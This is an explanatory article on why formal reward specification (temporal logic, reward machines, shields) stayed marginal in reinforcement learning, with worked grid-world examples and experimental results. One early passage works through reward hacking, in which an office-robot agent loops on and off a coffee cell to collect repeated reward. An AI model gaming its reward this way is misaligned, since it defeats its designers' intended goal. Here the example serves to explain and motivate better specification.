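# Why formal reward specification stayed marginal in mainstream reinforcement learning

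## How reinforcement learning agents are given goals, and what formal specification adds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, and training changes its behaviour to increase the total over time. The rule that produces these numbers is called the reward function, and a person usually writes it by hand. Since the 1990s some researchers have tried instead to state the agent's goal as a formal specification, which describes the wanted behaviour in a language with exact semantics so that a program can decide whether a run satisfies it. Their work has produced several families of methods, but most reinforcement learning still does not use them.

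### A small task and its reward

Much of this research uses the same toy problem, an office building laid out as a grid. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses it as a running example. The agent has to fetch coffee from a machine and deliver it to an office without stepping on fragile decorations. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the grid measures 12 by 9 cells and the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step.

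The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states S, here the 108 cells, and a set of actions A, here the four moves. Transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In the toy office every move works as intended, so each probability is 0 or 1; a robot with slipping wheels would need values in between. The model is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The usual reward function r(s, a, s′) likewise doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

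The last component is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. If γ = 0.9 and the only reward is 1 on delivery, a delivery in four steps is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, while a delivery in fourteen steps is worth about 0.25. Discounting therefore favours faster delivery, whether or not the designer cares about speed.

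The reward hypothesis is the belief that a sum of this kind can capture any goal or purpose. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a background assumption of the whole field.

### Why the agent's position is not enough

Parac and colleagues describe a short successful run. The agent starts in cell (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and moves down twice to the office at (4, 4), where it earns a reward of 1. If the agent skips the first two moves, its final step is still down from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but it arrives without coffee and should earn nothing. A function of only the last position and move can't return 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A reward like this, which depends on what happened earlier, is called non-Markovian.

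The policy has the same problem. The successful route crosses cell (4, 6) twice, and the agent must go left the first time and down the second. A policy that assigns one fixed action to each cell cannot do this. If it sends the agent left from (4, 6) and right from the coffee machine, the agent moves back and forth between the two cells forever.

A designer might try to patch the reward by giving 1 point for each entry into the coffee cell and 1 point for reaching the office, which ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the intended route then earns 1 + 0.9³, or about 1.73. Stepping on and off the coffee cell forever earns 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or about 5.26, so training would favour that behaviour. This is a small case of reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the stated reward through behaviour the designer did not want. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris,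 Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking among the reasons why conventionally trained robot policies remain hard to trust.

Adding one bit of memory fixes the original problem. Let u₀ stand for "no coffee yet" and u₁ for "coffee collected", and let the state be the pair of cell and memory value. This doubles the number of working states from 108 to 216. The reward for entering the office is 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀, and at (4, 6) the policy can choose left in u₀ and down in u₁. The current state again contains everything the reward depends on, so ordinary learning algorithms apply.

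A programmer can add that variable by hand. Alechina and Logan, in *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides on reward machines, say only that ordinary rewards make such tasks difficult "without task-specific modifications" to the states. Formal specification offers a way to derive the memory automatically from a statement of the task. This matters little for the coffee and office example, but more for a task with a dozen stages that the agent may complete in several orders.

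Abel and colleagues found a limit on Markov rewards that does not involve sequences. Suppose an environment has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts any policy that uses the first action in at least one state. Three of the four fixed policies are acceptable. A reward that makes all three equally good must value the two actions equally in each state, so the fourth policy, which never uses the first action, is just as good. A designer who lets the acceptable policies differ in score can avoid this problem by rewarding the first action slightly more. But they also proved that each of three general notions of "task" includes cases that no Markov reward function captures, and they provided efficient algorithms that detect these cases.

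### Labels, formulas and automata

A specification is written in terms of basic facts about the environment. The office task needs only three: *coffee* (the agent is at the machine), *office* and *plant*. After each move, the labelling function L returns the set of facts that are true. For the step from (4, 6) to (3, 6), it returns {coffee}. A whole run produces a sequence of these sets, and the specification is a condition on that sequence.

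The language that appears most often is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL takes the familiar "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) and adds operators for time:

- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
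- p U q ("until"): q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it.

The coffee task is then

F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬plant

The formula requires the agent to be at the coffee machine at some point, to be at the office then or later, and never to be on a plant. The English instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may enter the office before it fetches the coffee, but a formula must either allow this, as this one does, or forbid it. A designer who wants to forbid it can add ¬office U coffee, which keeps the agent out of the office until it has been to the machine.

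Software can translate a formula like this into an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that reads the labels one step at a time and tracks progress. The table shows an automaton for the coffee task, with the rewards that Toro Icarte and colleagues attach to its moves.

| Automaton state | Label just read | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | plant | failed | 0 |
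| u₀ | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee collected) | plant | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | office | done | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

On the four-step run above, the automaton stays in u₀ at the start, moves to u₁ when the agent reaches the coffee machine, remains in u₁ for two steps, and finishes when the agent reaches the office.

The formula and the table differ slightly, because LTL in its original form describes runs that never end. G ¬plant therefore still applies after the delivery, whereas the automaton in the table stops there. Alechina and Logan avoid the problem by using LTL on finite traces, a variant that evaluates formulas over the episode alone. Endless tasks need a different kind of automaton. For tasks such as Manganaris and colleagues' example of a robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, the usual choice is a Büchi automaton, which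 accepts a run if the run passes through certain marked states infinitely often.

Running the automaton alongside the environment gives a new MDP, the product, whose states are pairs (s, u). Writing δ for the automaton's transition rule, its probabilities are

p′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The environment changes state as it did before, and the automaton changes state according to the labels. The memory variable from the coffee example is this u, except that a translation program has now produced it from the formula. Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlatoLTL* that the full product doesn't have to be built. Their system updates the automaton's state at each step and passes it to the policy along with the observation.

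However, the automaton can grow large. Adding "fetch the mail too, in either order" to the coffee task raises the number of working states from two to four, which is harmless. But Alechina and Logan warn that in the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and the product grows with it.

The labelling function is a more ordinary weak point. In a grid it is a lookup table. On a real robot it must detect from camera images or other sensor data whether the gripper holds a cup, and it will sometimes be wrong. Parac and colleagues note that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect labels, and that errors in detecting events cause those methods to learn the wrong machine. A proof that a policy satisfies a formula is also a proof about the labels, so if the labels are wrong, the robot may not do what the formula specifies.

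### Stating the task and guiding the learning

A numerical reward defines what counts as success and also gives the agent hints along the way, which Abel and colleagues call "bread crumbs". In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) argue that reward engineering conflates these two functions. In their example, the designer of a warehouse robot that carries boxes has to decide how large the penalty for a collision should be relative to the reward for a delivery, and how often to give feedback. The same number encodes both choices, although the first affects what the robot should do and the second mainly affects how fast it learns.

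In the office example, suppose delivery earns 1, stepping on a plant subtracts 0.3 without ending the episode, and γ is 0.9. The short route takes four steps and crosses a plant on the second, so it is worth 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. If the clean detour takes six steps, it is worth 0.59, and the trained agent avoids the plant. If the detour takes fourteen steps, it is worth 0.25, and the agent steps on the plant. The same reward function thus produces different behaviour on different maps. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a variant of LTL to remove this dependence on the environment. The paper compares a reward function to a program, the MDP to its input and the policy to its output. In these terms, the office designer would have to rewrite the program for each new input. Under the automaton in the table, a run that touches a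 plant earns nothing, so any clean route beats it, however long.

The same automaton is hard to learn from because it gives a reward only on delivery, and an agent that starts by moving at random will rarely reach the coffee machine and then the office. Designers respond with reward shaping, adding rewards that make learning easier, but careless shaping brings back the shuttling agent. In one safe form of shaping, the designer picks a function Φ that estimates how promising each state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy therefore collects the same total bonus, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

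Writing a specification therefore does the first job but leaves much of the second. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) observe in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* that users often write specifications that are logically correct but too coarse to learn from. In one example, an agent must cross a nine-room building through a middle region that contains an inescapable trap. A path to the goal exists, so the specification is satisfiable, but an agent that enters the region at the wrong place gets stuck. Their program detects such failures from the agent's own runs and narrows the specification to exclude the trap. Cloete and colleagues add safe shaping based on rough measures of how close each basic fact is to being true. Together with a better encoding of the goal's parameters, this raised success rates from near zero to between 75 and 97 per cent in the hardest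 of their robotics environments. Both results favour the methods, but they also mean that a team adopting formal specifications still has to work on the learning signal, which is extra work to weigh against the gain in clarity.

### Three lines of work, and what "marginal" means

Three lines of research build on these ideas. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines, which are automata that give out rewards as in the table. Learning algorithms can exploit their structure. Work on temporal logic objectives trains agents to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula, and Jackermeier and Abate (2025), in *DeepLTL*, do this for agents that must handle many different formulas. For some formulas, there are proven limits on what any algorithm can learn. The third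 line uses shields, which block unsafe actions while the agent runs and leave its reward unchanged. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that a shield's guarantee holds only relative to the model of the environment used to compute it.

A technique is mainstream in reinforcement learning if leading laboratories train their systems with it, standard software supports it, textbooks teach it and common benchmarks require it. It is marginal if it is absent from those places. Researchers in the area describe numerical reward as the default. Abel and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, called Markov reward functions the standard in 2021, and in 2025 Ambadkar and colleagues wrote that most algorithms still assume a carefully engineered numerical reward.

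The field's main conferences have accepted papers on formal specification, so exclusion from them does not explain why these methods have stayed out of common use. The first reward machine paper received an oral presentation in 2018 at ICML, one of the three main machine learning conferences. *DeepLTL* appeared at ICLR in 2025. The main track of NeurIPS that year included *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), on agents that follow LTL instructions they have not met in training, and *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025), on making a shield's decisions understandable to people.

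## Reward machines and the earlier work on history-dependent rewards

The idea of deriving an agent's memory from a formula is 22 years older than the first reward machine paper. It began in planning, where a program receives a complete model of the environment, including the transition probabilities, and computes a policy without trial and error. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that designers often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and that a suitable set of states is hard to build by hand. They attached the rewards to temporal logic formulas instead, and gave an algorithm that converts the result into an equivalent ordinary MDP. The original problem, before conversion, is usually called a decision process with non-Markovian rewards.

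### Planning with a known model

Their logic describes the past. Where LTL has "eventually", past LTL has "once", meaning now or at some earlier step, and it also has "previously" and "since". A reward function is a list of formulas, each with a number. At every step the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the run so far. The coffee reward becomes

(office ∧ once coffee) : 1

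This gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the office after fetching coffee. To reward only the first delivery, the designer adds the condition that the formula has not been true before.

The conversion to an MDP works because such formulas can be updated one step at a time. "Once coffee" is true now if coffee is true now, or if "once coffee" was true one step ago. The program therefore stores one truth value and updates it after each move, which gives the same one-bit memory as u₀ and u₁ in the office example. Other formulas need much more memory. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011; first published in a journal in 2006) gives the example of a reward for "p was true exactly k steps ago". This takes k bits, because the program has to remember p for each of the last k steps. With k = 20, each state of the environment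 can split into as many as 1,048,576 versions.

The size of the environment was also a problem. An environment described by n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, and the 1996 algorithm listed them all. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) avoided this by starting from a compact description, in which decision trees give the effect of each action on each variable, and adding the memory bits as extra variables. The planning program works directly on the trees and can drop memory that turns out to be irrelevant. For example, suppose an agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order, but the trip is too risky in bad weather. The program can then ignore when the order came in for bad-weather states.

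Thiébaux and colleagues developed a method that builds only the states a forward search visits, and wrote the first reported software for this class of problems. Their hardest test was an elevator problem with a reward of 50 for serving a passenger and history-dependent bonuses of 10 for carrying a passenger in one direction only, 5 for keeping a supervised passenger accompanied throughout, and 2 for a non-stop trip. The software could handle only very small cases. A planner for the classical version of the problem, which has fixed goals instead of rewards, had already solved cases with 20 passengers and 40 floors in about 1,000 seconds on a much less powerful computer. Thiébaux and colleagues also entered their software in the first international probabilistic planning competition, but none of the competition's problems had non-Markovian rewards.

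These methods took the transition probabilities as input, which probably explains why they stayed within planning. The memory did not require those probabilities, since a program can update "once coffee" from the current labels alone, and the same bit could have run alongside an environment the agent had to learn about. But the algorithms that produced the policies needed the full model, and most of the research effort went into keeping the number of states small enough for them. Planning also hid the difficulty of building a labelling function, which became important later. A state in these papers is a list of which basic facts are true, so nobody has to build one.

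Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi updated this line of work in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (2018), the same year reward machines appeared. They used a logic over finite runs that includes regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. One of their examples rewards a physician who checks a patient and then updates the record, repeats this any number of times, and uploads the records occasionally and always at the end. If a, b and c stand for checking, updating and uploading, the pattern is ((a; b)\*; c)\*. The same requirement takes five conditions in LTL on finite traces, and it may have no equivalent formula if the activities can overlap.

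Brafman and colleagues translated each reward formula into its own automaton and ran all the automata alongside the MDP. They proved that if each automaton is as small as possible, the combined model is too, so a designer can add a reward later without rebuilding the rest. Their method did not remove the worst-case growth of the automata, but they cited experiments in which the size was usually manageable. They left reinforcement learning to future work.

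### What a reward machine is

Icarte and colleagues approached the problem from reinforcement learning. An agent cannot know the transition probabilities of a new environment in advance, but a person has programmed the reward function, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the agent. A reward machine gives the learning algorithm the whole rule for computing rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent only the reward for the current step.

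Formally, the machine consists of four parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states
- u₀, the state in which it starts
- δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state from the current one and the set σ of facts that the labelling function returns
- δᵣ(u, u′), which gives the reward function for the move from u to u′.

The automaton for the coffee task in the previous section is what Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, because each move gives a fixed reward. In the general definition, each move returns a reward function, so the reward can also depend on the environment. For example, a robot's reward machine can subtract a penalty for large forces at every step. In a longer paper, the same group, cited as Toro Icarte and colleagues, attached the reward functions to machine states and added terminal states that end the episode.

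If the agent has to deliver both coffee and mail, and may collect them in either order, the machine looks like this (leaving out the plants):

| Machine state | Fact that triggers a move | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (carrying nothing) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | mail | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ (has coffee) | mail | u₃ | 0 |
| u₂ (has mail) | coffee | u₃ | 0 |
| u₃ (has both) | office | u₄ (done) | 1 |

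For any other label, the machine stays in its current state and gives a reward of 0. Suppose the agent picks up the mail, walks through the office, fetches the coffee and returns to the office. The machine moves from u₀ to u₂ when the agent picks up the mail, stays in u₂ during the first visit to the office, moves to u₃ when the agent gets the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 on the second visit to the office.

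A reward machine with one state can express any Markovian reward function. With more states, it can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish. It can therefore specify loops, such as patrolling four rooms forever, and tasks whose steps can be done in more than one order. It cannot count without limit, so it cannot base its reward on how many times the agent has visited a room if that number has no upper bound.

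*LTL and Beyond* (2019), by Alberto Camacho and four co-authors, proposed that designers write the reward in whatever formal language they prefer and let software translate it into a reward machine. Learning algorithms then need to support only one format. Toro Icarte and colleagues report that a translation tool exists for some of these languages.

### How the machine speeds up learning

The algorithms build on Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate q(s, a) of the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move with reward r and next state s′, it adjusts the estimate:

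q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α [r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)]

Here the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. The agent can apply this rule unchanged to pairs of environment state and machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this method as their baseline. It gives the agent memory but makes no other use of the machine.

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state and updates all of them after every move. This is possible because δᵤ and δᵣ are known, so the algorithm can calculate what the machine would have done if it had been in another state when the agent moved.

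Suppose the agent in the simple coffee task steps down from (4, 5) into the office at (4, 4) without coffee. The baseline updates only the estimate for u₀, where the move gave no reward. QRM also calculates that the same move in u₁ would have finished the task and given a reward of 1. With α = 0.5 and estimates that start at zero, the value of moving down from (4, 5) in u₁ rises to 0.5. If the agent walks the same way again, the value of moving down from (4, 6) in u₁ rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. By the time the agent first finds the coffee machine, it has learned part of the route from there to the office.

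Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) uses the same idea but is easier to program. For each real move, it creates one artificial record per machine state and passes all the records to an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm must be able to learn from behaviour other than its own, as Q-learning can. CRM and QRM make identical updates with lookup tables but differ with neural networks, because QRM trains one network for each machine state and CRM trains a single network for all of them.

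The hierarchical variant, HRM, learns a small policy for each possible transition of the machine, such as "get from u₀ to u₁", and a higher-level policy that chooses among them. Each small policy earns a bonus for reaching its target quickly, which makes early progress fast but leads the agent to ignore how one step affects the next. If a building has two coffee machines, the agent goes to the nearer one, even when using the other would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

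Automated reward shaping instead treats the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose any label, and calculates the value v(u) of each machine state. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, this gives v(u₁) = 1 and v(u₀) = 0.9. The algorithm then applies the shaping formula from the previous section with Φ = −v. Waiting in u₀ now earns 0.09 per step and waiting in u₁ earns 0.1, so the agent gets slightly more reward while holding coffee.

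The same formula gives a bonus of 0.9 for stepping on a plant before fetching the coffee. This does not change the best policy, because the bonuses from the start of the episode always add up to 0.9. An agent that steps on a plant at once gets 0.9, and one that waits in u₀ forever gets 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + …, which is also 0.9. The four-step delivery gets 0.9 plus the original 0.73. But a learner that has not yet found the office gets a large immediate reward for stepping on a plant. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which arises because the method must give all terminal states the same potential.

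The table compares the methods. The times are averages for training on four office tasks on one processor core.

| Method | Updates after each move | Reaches a best policy with lookup tables? | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on the product | one | yes | 2.9 seconds |
| Q-learning with automated shaping | one | yes | 3.7 seconds |
| CRM (the same as QRM here) | one per machine state | yes | 32.1 seconds |
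| HRM | one per machine transition | not always | 38.6 seconds |

"Yes" means the guarantee holds in the limit, if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. None of these guarantees applies to neural networks.

### The experiments

Icarte and colleagues tested QRM in 2018 against ordinary Q-learning on the product and two hierarchical learners, one of which also used the reward machine to discard useless options. They ran the office grid experiment 30 times, with the agent learning four tasks at once. QRM soon solved all four optimally. The hierarchical learners settled on worse policies, and ordinary Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end of training. The results were similar in a grid modelled on the game Minecraft, with ten crafting tasks on ten random maps.

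A third environment, water world, replaced the grid with coloured balls that bounce around a box. The agent had to touch balls in a given order. Because positions and speeds are continuous, the authors used neural networks. This version of QRM clearly outperformed the alternatives here too, although it no longer had a guarantee.

These experiments all trained the agent on several tasks together, which favours a method that reuses experience. Toro Icarte and colleagues later wrote that this design had led people to think QRM worked only for multiple tasks, and they added experiments with one task. On the hardest office task, CRM still learned faster than ordinary Q-learning, but by a smaller margin.

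They also tested a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. In one task the robot ran back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, and a reward machine with a loop gave a reward of 1,000 for each lap. Over 20 runs, CRM reached an average of nine laps and HRM about six. The robot trained with HRM ran at full speed to each point and overshot, while the one trained with CRM learned to slow down before turning. The baseline algorithm did no better than random movement even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing. In another task the robot had to pass four intermediate points and reach a fifth. HRM did this in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. Which method works best depends on the task, and a designer may have to try both.

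Automated reward shaping helped CRM and ordinary Q-learning in the grid environments. It did not help with continuous states, and it made every method worse when the agent learned all the water world tasks together.

In these results, agents need far fewer moves, but the savings in computing time are less clear. For the ten water world tasks, training took 3.1 hours with the baseline, 23.4 with CRM and 37.1 with HRM. Some of the extra work can run in parallel, and on the cheetah tasks CRM took about as long as the baseline. Still, a team with a fast simulator can generate extra moves quickly, so it gains less from these methods than a team that trains on a physical robot. When the baseline never finds a reward, as in the lap task, the reward machine is worth the extra computing time in either setting.

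In 2021, Camacho, Varley and colleagues at Google's robotics division applied the method to camera images in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*. They simulated a robot arm that picks up and places blocks using images from an overhead camera. They compared four versions of DQN (Q-learning with a neural network): the plain version, one with shaped rewards, one that also received the machine state as input, and one with both additions. They built the reward machines from demonstrations, using hard-coded detectors for facts such as "the red block is in the gripper".

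The shaped reward depends on the distance to the goal. A machine state d steps from the goal has potential γᵈ, and γ was 0.7 in the stacking task. With two blocks on the table, the goal is two steps away (pick, then place), so the potential is 0.49. A correct pick gives a shaped reward of 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0. A useless "place" leaves the robot two steps from the goal and gives 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147. The network's estimates for the two actions should therefore be 0 and −0.147.

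With both additions, the network's estimates were −0.021 and −0.152. With shaping alone, they were −0.073 and −0.090, so close that the robot sometimes tried to place a block it had not picked up. The correct action depended on whether one or two red blocks were visible, and the network had trouble learning to use that difference.

The longest task was to put three coloured blocks into their bins. The version with both the machine state and shaping learned a good policy in 2,000 training steps, while the version with shaping alone needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate. The abstract reports a sixfold reduction, but these figures give a fivefold one. The version with the machine state alone did not learn a good policy.

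This gain came from the detectors, which gave the agent accurate information about what was in the picture. The machine held no memory of earlier steps, because each of its states in the study corresponded to exactly one combination of detected facts. When Camacho and colleagues made the stage of the task easy to see, by changing the colour of the blocks whenever the gripper held one, shaping alone worked just as well. The policy with both additions also takes the machine state as an input, so it still needs working detectors after training, whereas a policy trained with shaping alone needs only the camera image.

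### Who supplies the labels

The detectors in the block experiments had access to the simulator. Camacho and colleagues suggest that on a real robot, engineers could write rules based on sensor readings or train image classifiers. It is easy to detect whether the robot is holding something from the opening of the gripper or the air flow through a suction cup. Detecting that a patient has taken a pill or that a room is tidy would take much more work, and each new kind of task involves new facts to detect.

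Small error rates cause large problems because a single error can have a lasting effect on the machine's state. Suppose a detector wrongly reports coffee in 1 per cent of steps, independently each time. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. One false report moves the machine to u₁, and it never moves back. The agent then earns its reward by walking to the office without coffee. CRM can spread such errors further, since it uses each label to update the estimates for every machine state.

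Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed perfect detectors, which they call unrealistic for many real problems. They list as an open question what the reward machine should do when a detector is known to fail with some probability. More recent research has tried several ways to reduce the work or the risk.

Several groups have written programs that infer a reward machine from the agent's experience, and Camacho and colleagues built theirs from demonstrations, so the designer doesn't have to write the machine. But most of these methods assume correct labels, and Toro Icarte and colleagues knew of no way to learn the machine and the labels together. Camacho and colleagues also took their detectors as given. Where the facts are hard to detect, then, learning the machine saves the designer only the smaller part of the work.

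**Allowing for noise.** In 2026, Parac and colleagues studied how to learn and run reward machines in noisy environments. One general way to handle noise is to track a probability for each machine state instead of a single current state. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the agent has just reached the coffee machine, and the detector reports coffee in 95 per cent of true cases and 1 per cent of false ones. If the detector reports coffee, the probability that the agent has it is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0098), or about 66 per cent. An agent whose policy receives this probability can go back and check before walking to the office. This prevents much of the harm from occasional errors, but it still requires a detector, and someone has to measure the detector's error rates on examples with known answers.

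In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use a version of LTL on finite traces whose formulas take numerical values instead of only true or false. Their software turns a formula into a monitor that gives the agent frequent feedback, which addresses the problem of rewards that arrive only at the end of a long task. The monitor works with any learning algorithm, but it needs a labelling function as input, so it does not solve the labelling problem.

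In 2018, Icarte and colleagues suggested training a network to turn spoken or written commands into policies, using random reward machines that a program would generate along with descriptions in ordinary language. Large language models can draft a reward machine directly from an English instruction and write the code for its detectors. In a simulator, that code can read object positions directly, and a person can check the result against the instruction, which removes most of the manual work.

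On a robot with a camera, a pretrained vision model could answer questions such as "is the gripper holding a cup?" without new training data for each fact. This would reduce the work of labelling more than any of the other approaches. But the answers would still contain errors, and the 63 per cent in the coffee example came from a detector that raised a false alarm only once in a hundred steps. To rely on the reward machine, a team would have to test the vision model in the robot's own surroundings for each fact the machine uses.

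## Temporal logic objectives and the proofs of what cannot be learned

The designer of a reward machine still chooses the numbers it gives out. With a temporal logic objective, the designer writes only a formula, and the agent looks for the policy most likely to satisfy it. A policy that delivers the coffee without touching a plant in 90 per cent of runs has a value of 0.9. Verification software can compute the best policy if the transition probabilities are known. Since 2014 researchers have tried to do the same when the agent has to learn about its environment by acting in it. Their methods work on small problems, but they have proved that for many formulas no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a number of steps fixed in advance.

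### From a formula to a reward

Most methods run the formula's automaton alongside the environment, as a reward machine does, and attach rewards to its states so that an ordinary learning algorithm can learn a policy. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, used a Rabin automaton, which can represent any LTL formula. It has a list of pairs (G, B) of sets of states, and it accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. The agent learns a separate policy for each pair, earning a positive reward in G, a negative reward in B and nothing elsewhere.

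Sadigh and colleagues proved that this works when some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. The right values depend on the environment, so in practice the designer has to guess them. If every policy has some chance of failing, the guarantee does not apply.

The first test was a 5 by 5 grid in which the agent had to keep visiting regions A and B forever and never enter region C. It learned a suitable policy over 600 trials of 200 steps, with rewards of 500 and −500 and a discount factor of 0.98. The second test was a simulated road network with two sets of traffic lights. The formula required two queues to stay at or below 30 vehicles from some point on, two others to keep returning to 10 or fewer, and one light to stay red for at least 45 seconds at a time. The traffic model had 320 states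 and the automaton 37, for 11,840 combinations. A policy computed from a rough traffic model did not fully satisfy the formula, but further learning on the accurate simulation produced one that often did.

*Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) does not use discounting. Its agent estimates transition probabilities by counting the transitions it sees. It plans as if reaching any poorly explored state counted as success, so each plan leads either towards the real goal or towards something new. The algorithm has a PAC guarantee, but it needs as input a number of steps, T, within which the best policy comes close to its eventual probability of success.

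In an example with eight states and T = 15, the agent needed 274,968 steps to get within 0.01 of the best value with 95 per cent confidence. It had found the best policy by step 204,468 and spent the remaining steps confirming it. With a tolerance of 0.05, it stopped after 55,321 steps, and its policy succeeded from the starting state with probability 0.22, compared with 0.22445 for the best policy.

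Later methods mostly returned to rewards. *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2018) used a type of Büchi automaton and gave a fixed reward whenever the run reached an accepting state. Hahn, Perez and colleagues showed in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that this can select the wrong policy when the discount factor is below 1. In their scheme, each visit to an accepting state ends the run with a small probability 1 − λ, and the agent maximises the probability of ending this way. That probability is 1 for a run that keeps visiting accepting states, but can be lower if the visits stop.

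If λ is too low, the agent can make the wrong choice. Suppose a patrol robot has two routes. On the first, it has a 0.2 per cent chance of breaking down after each round, so it will eventually break down, and its probability of patrolling forever is 0. The second carries a single 20 per cent risk at the start and none afterwards, so the probability is 0.8. With λ = 0.99, the first route scores about 0.83 and the second 0.8, so the agent chooses the route that is certain to fail. With λ = 0.999, the first route's score drops to about 0.33 and the agent chooses correctly. But a designer who does not know the breakdown rate cannot tell whether 0.999 is high enough.

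Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used two discount factors instead. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ₁ and discount later rewards by γ₁. All other states give no reward and discount by γ₂, which is closer to 1. A run that stays in accepting states forever has a total discounted reward of (1 − γ₁)(1 + γ₁ + γ₁² + …) = 1, so the expected total approximates the probability of satisfying the formula. Maximizing this total yields the best policy once the discount factors are close enough to 1, but how close again depends on the transition probabilities. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) groups these methods as "LTL-in-the-limit", because they match the original formula only at parameter values that no one can use in practice.

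### Rewards that measure how nearly a run succeeds

In the methods above, the reward depends only on which automaton states the run visits. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) instead calculated a score for the whole run, called the robustness degree. The score is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. "Always" takes the minimum score over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts' scores.

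Suppose a robot arm must eventually come within 0.2 metres of a goal and always stay more than 0.5 metres from an obstacle. In one run it gets no closer than 0.6 metres to the goal and keeps at least 0.8 metres from the obstacle. The first part scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and the second scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The run's score is the lower of the two, −0.4. If the next run gets as close as 0.5 metres to the goal and keeps the same distance from the obstacle, the score rises to −0.3, so the agent receives useful feedback before it has ever succeeded.

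Li and colleagues compared this reward with hand-written ones on a simulated arm with three joints. When the arm only had to reach one goal and avoid two obstacles, a well-tuned reward based on distances did about as well. When it had to visit three goals in order without returning to any of them, the robustness reward did much better, and the agent learned nothing useful from a reward given only for particular events. They measured all results by robustness degree, which favours the method that trains on it.

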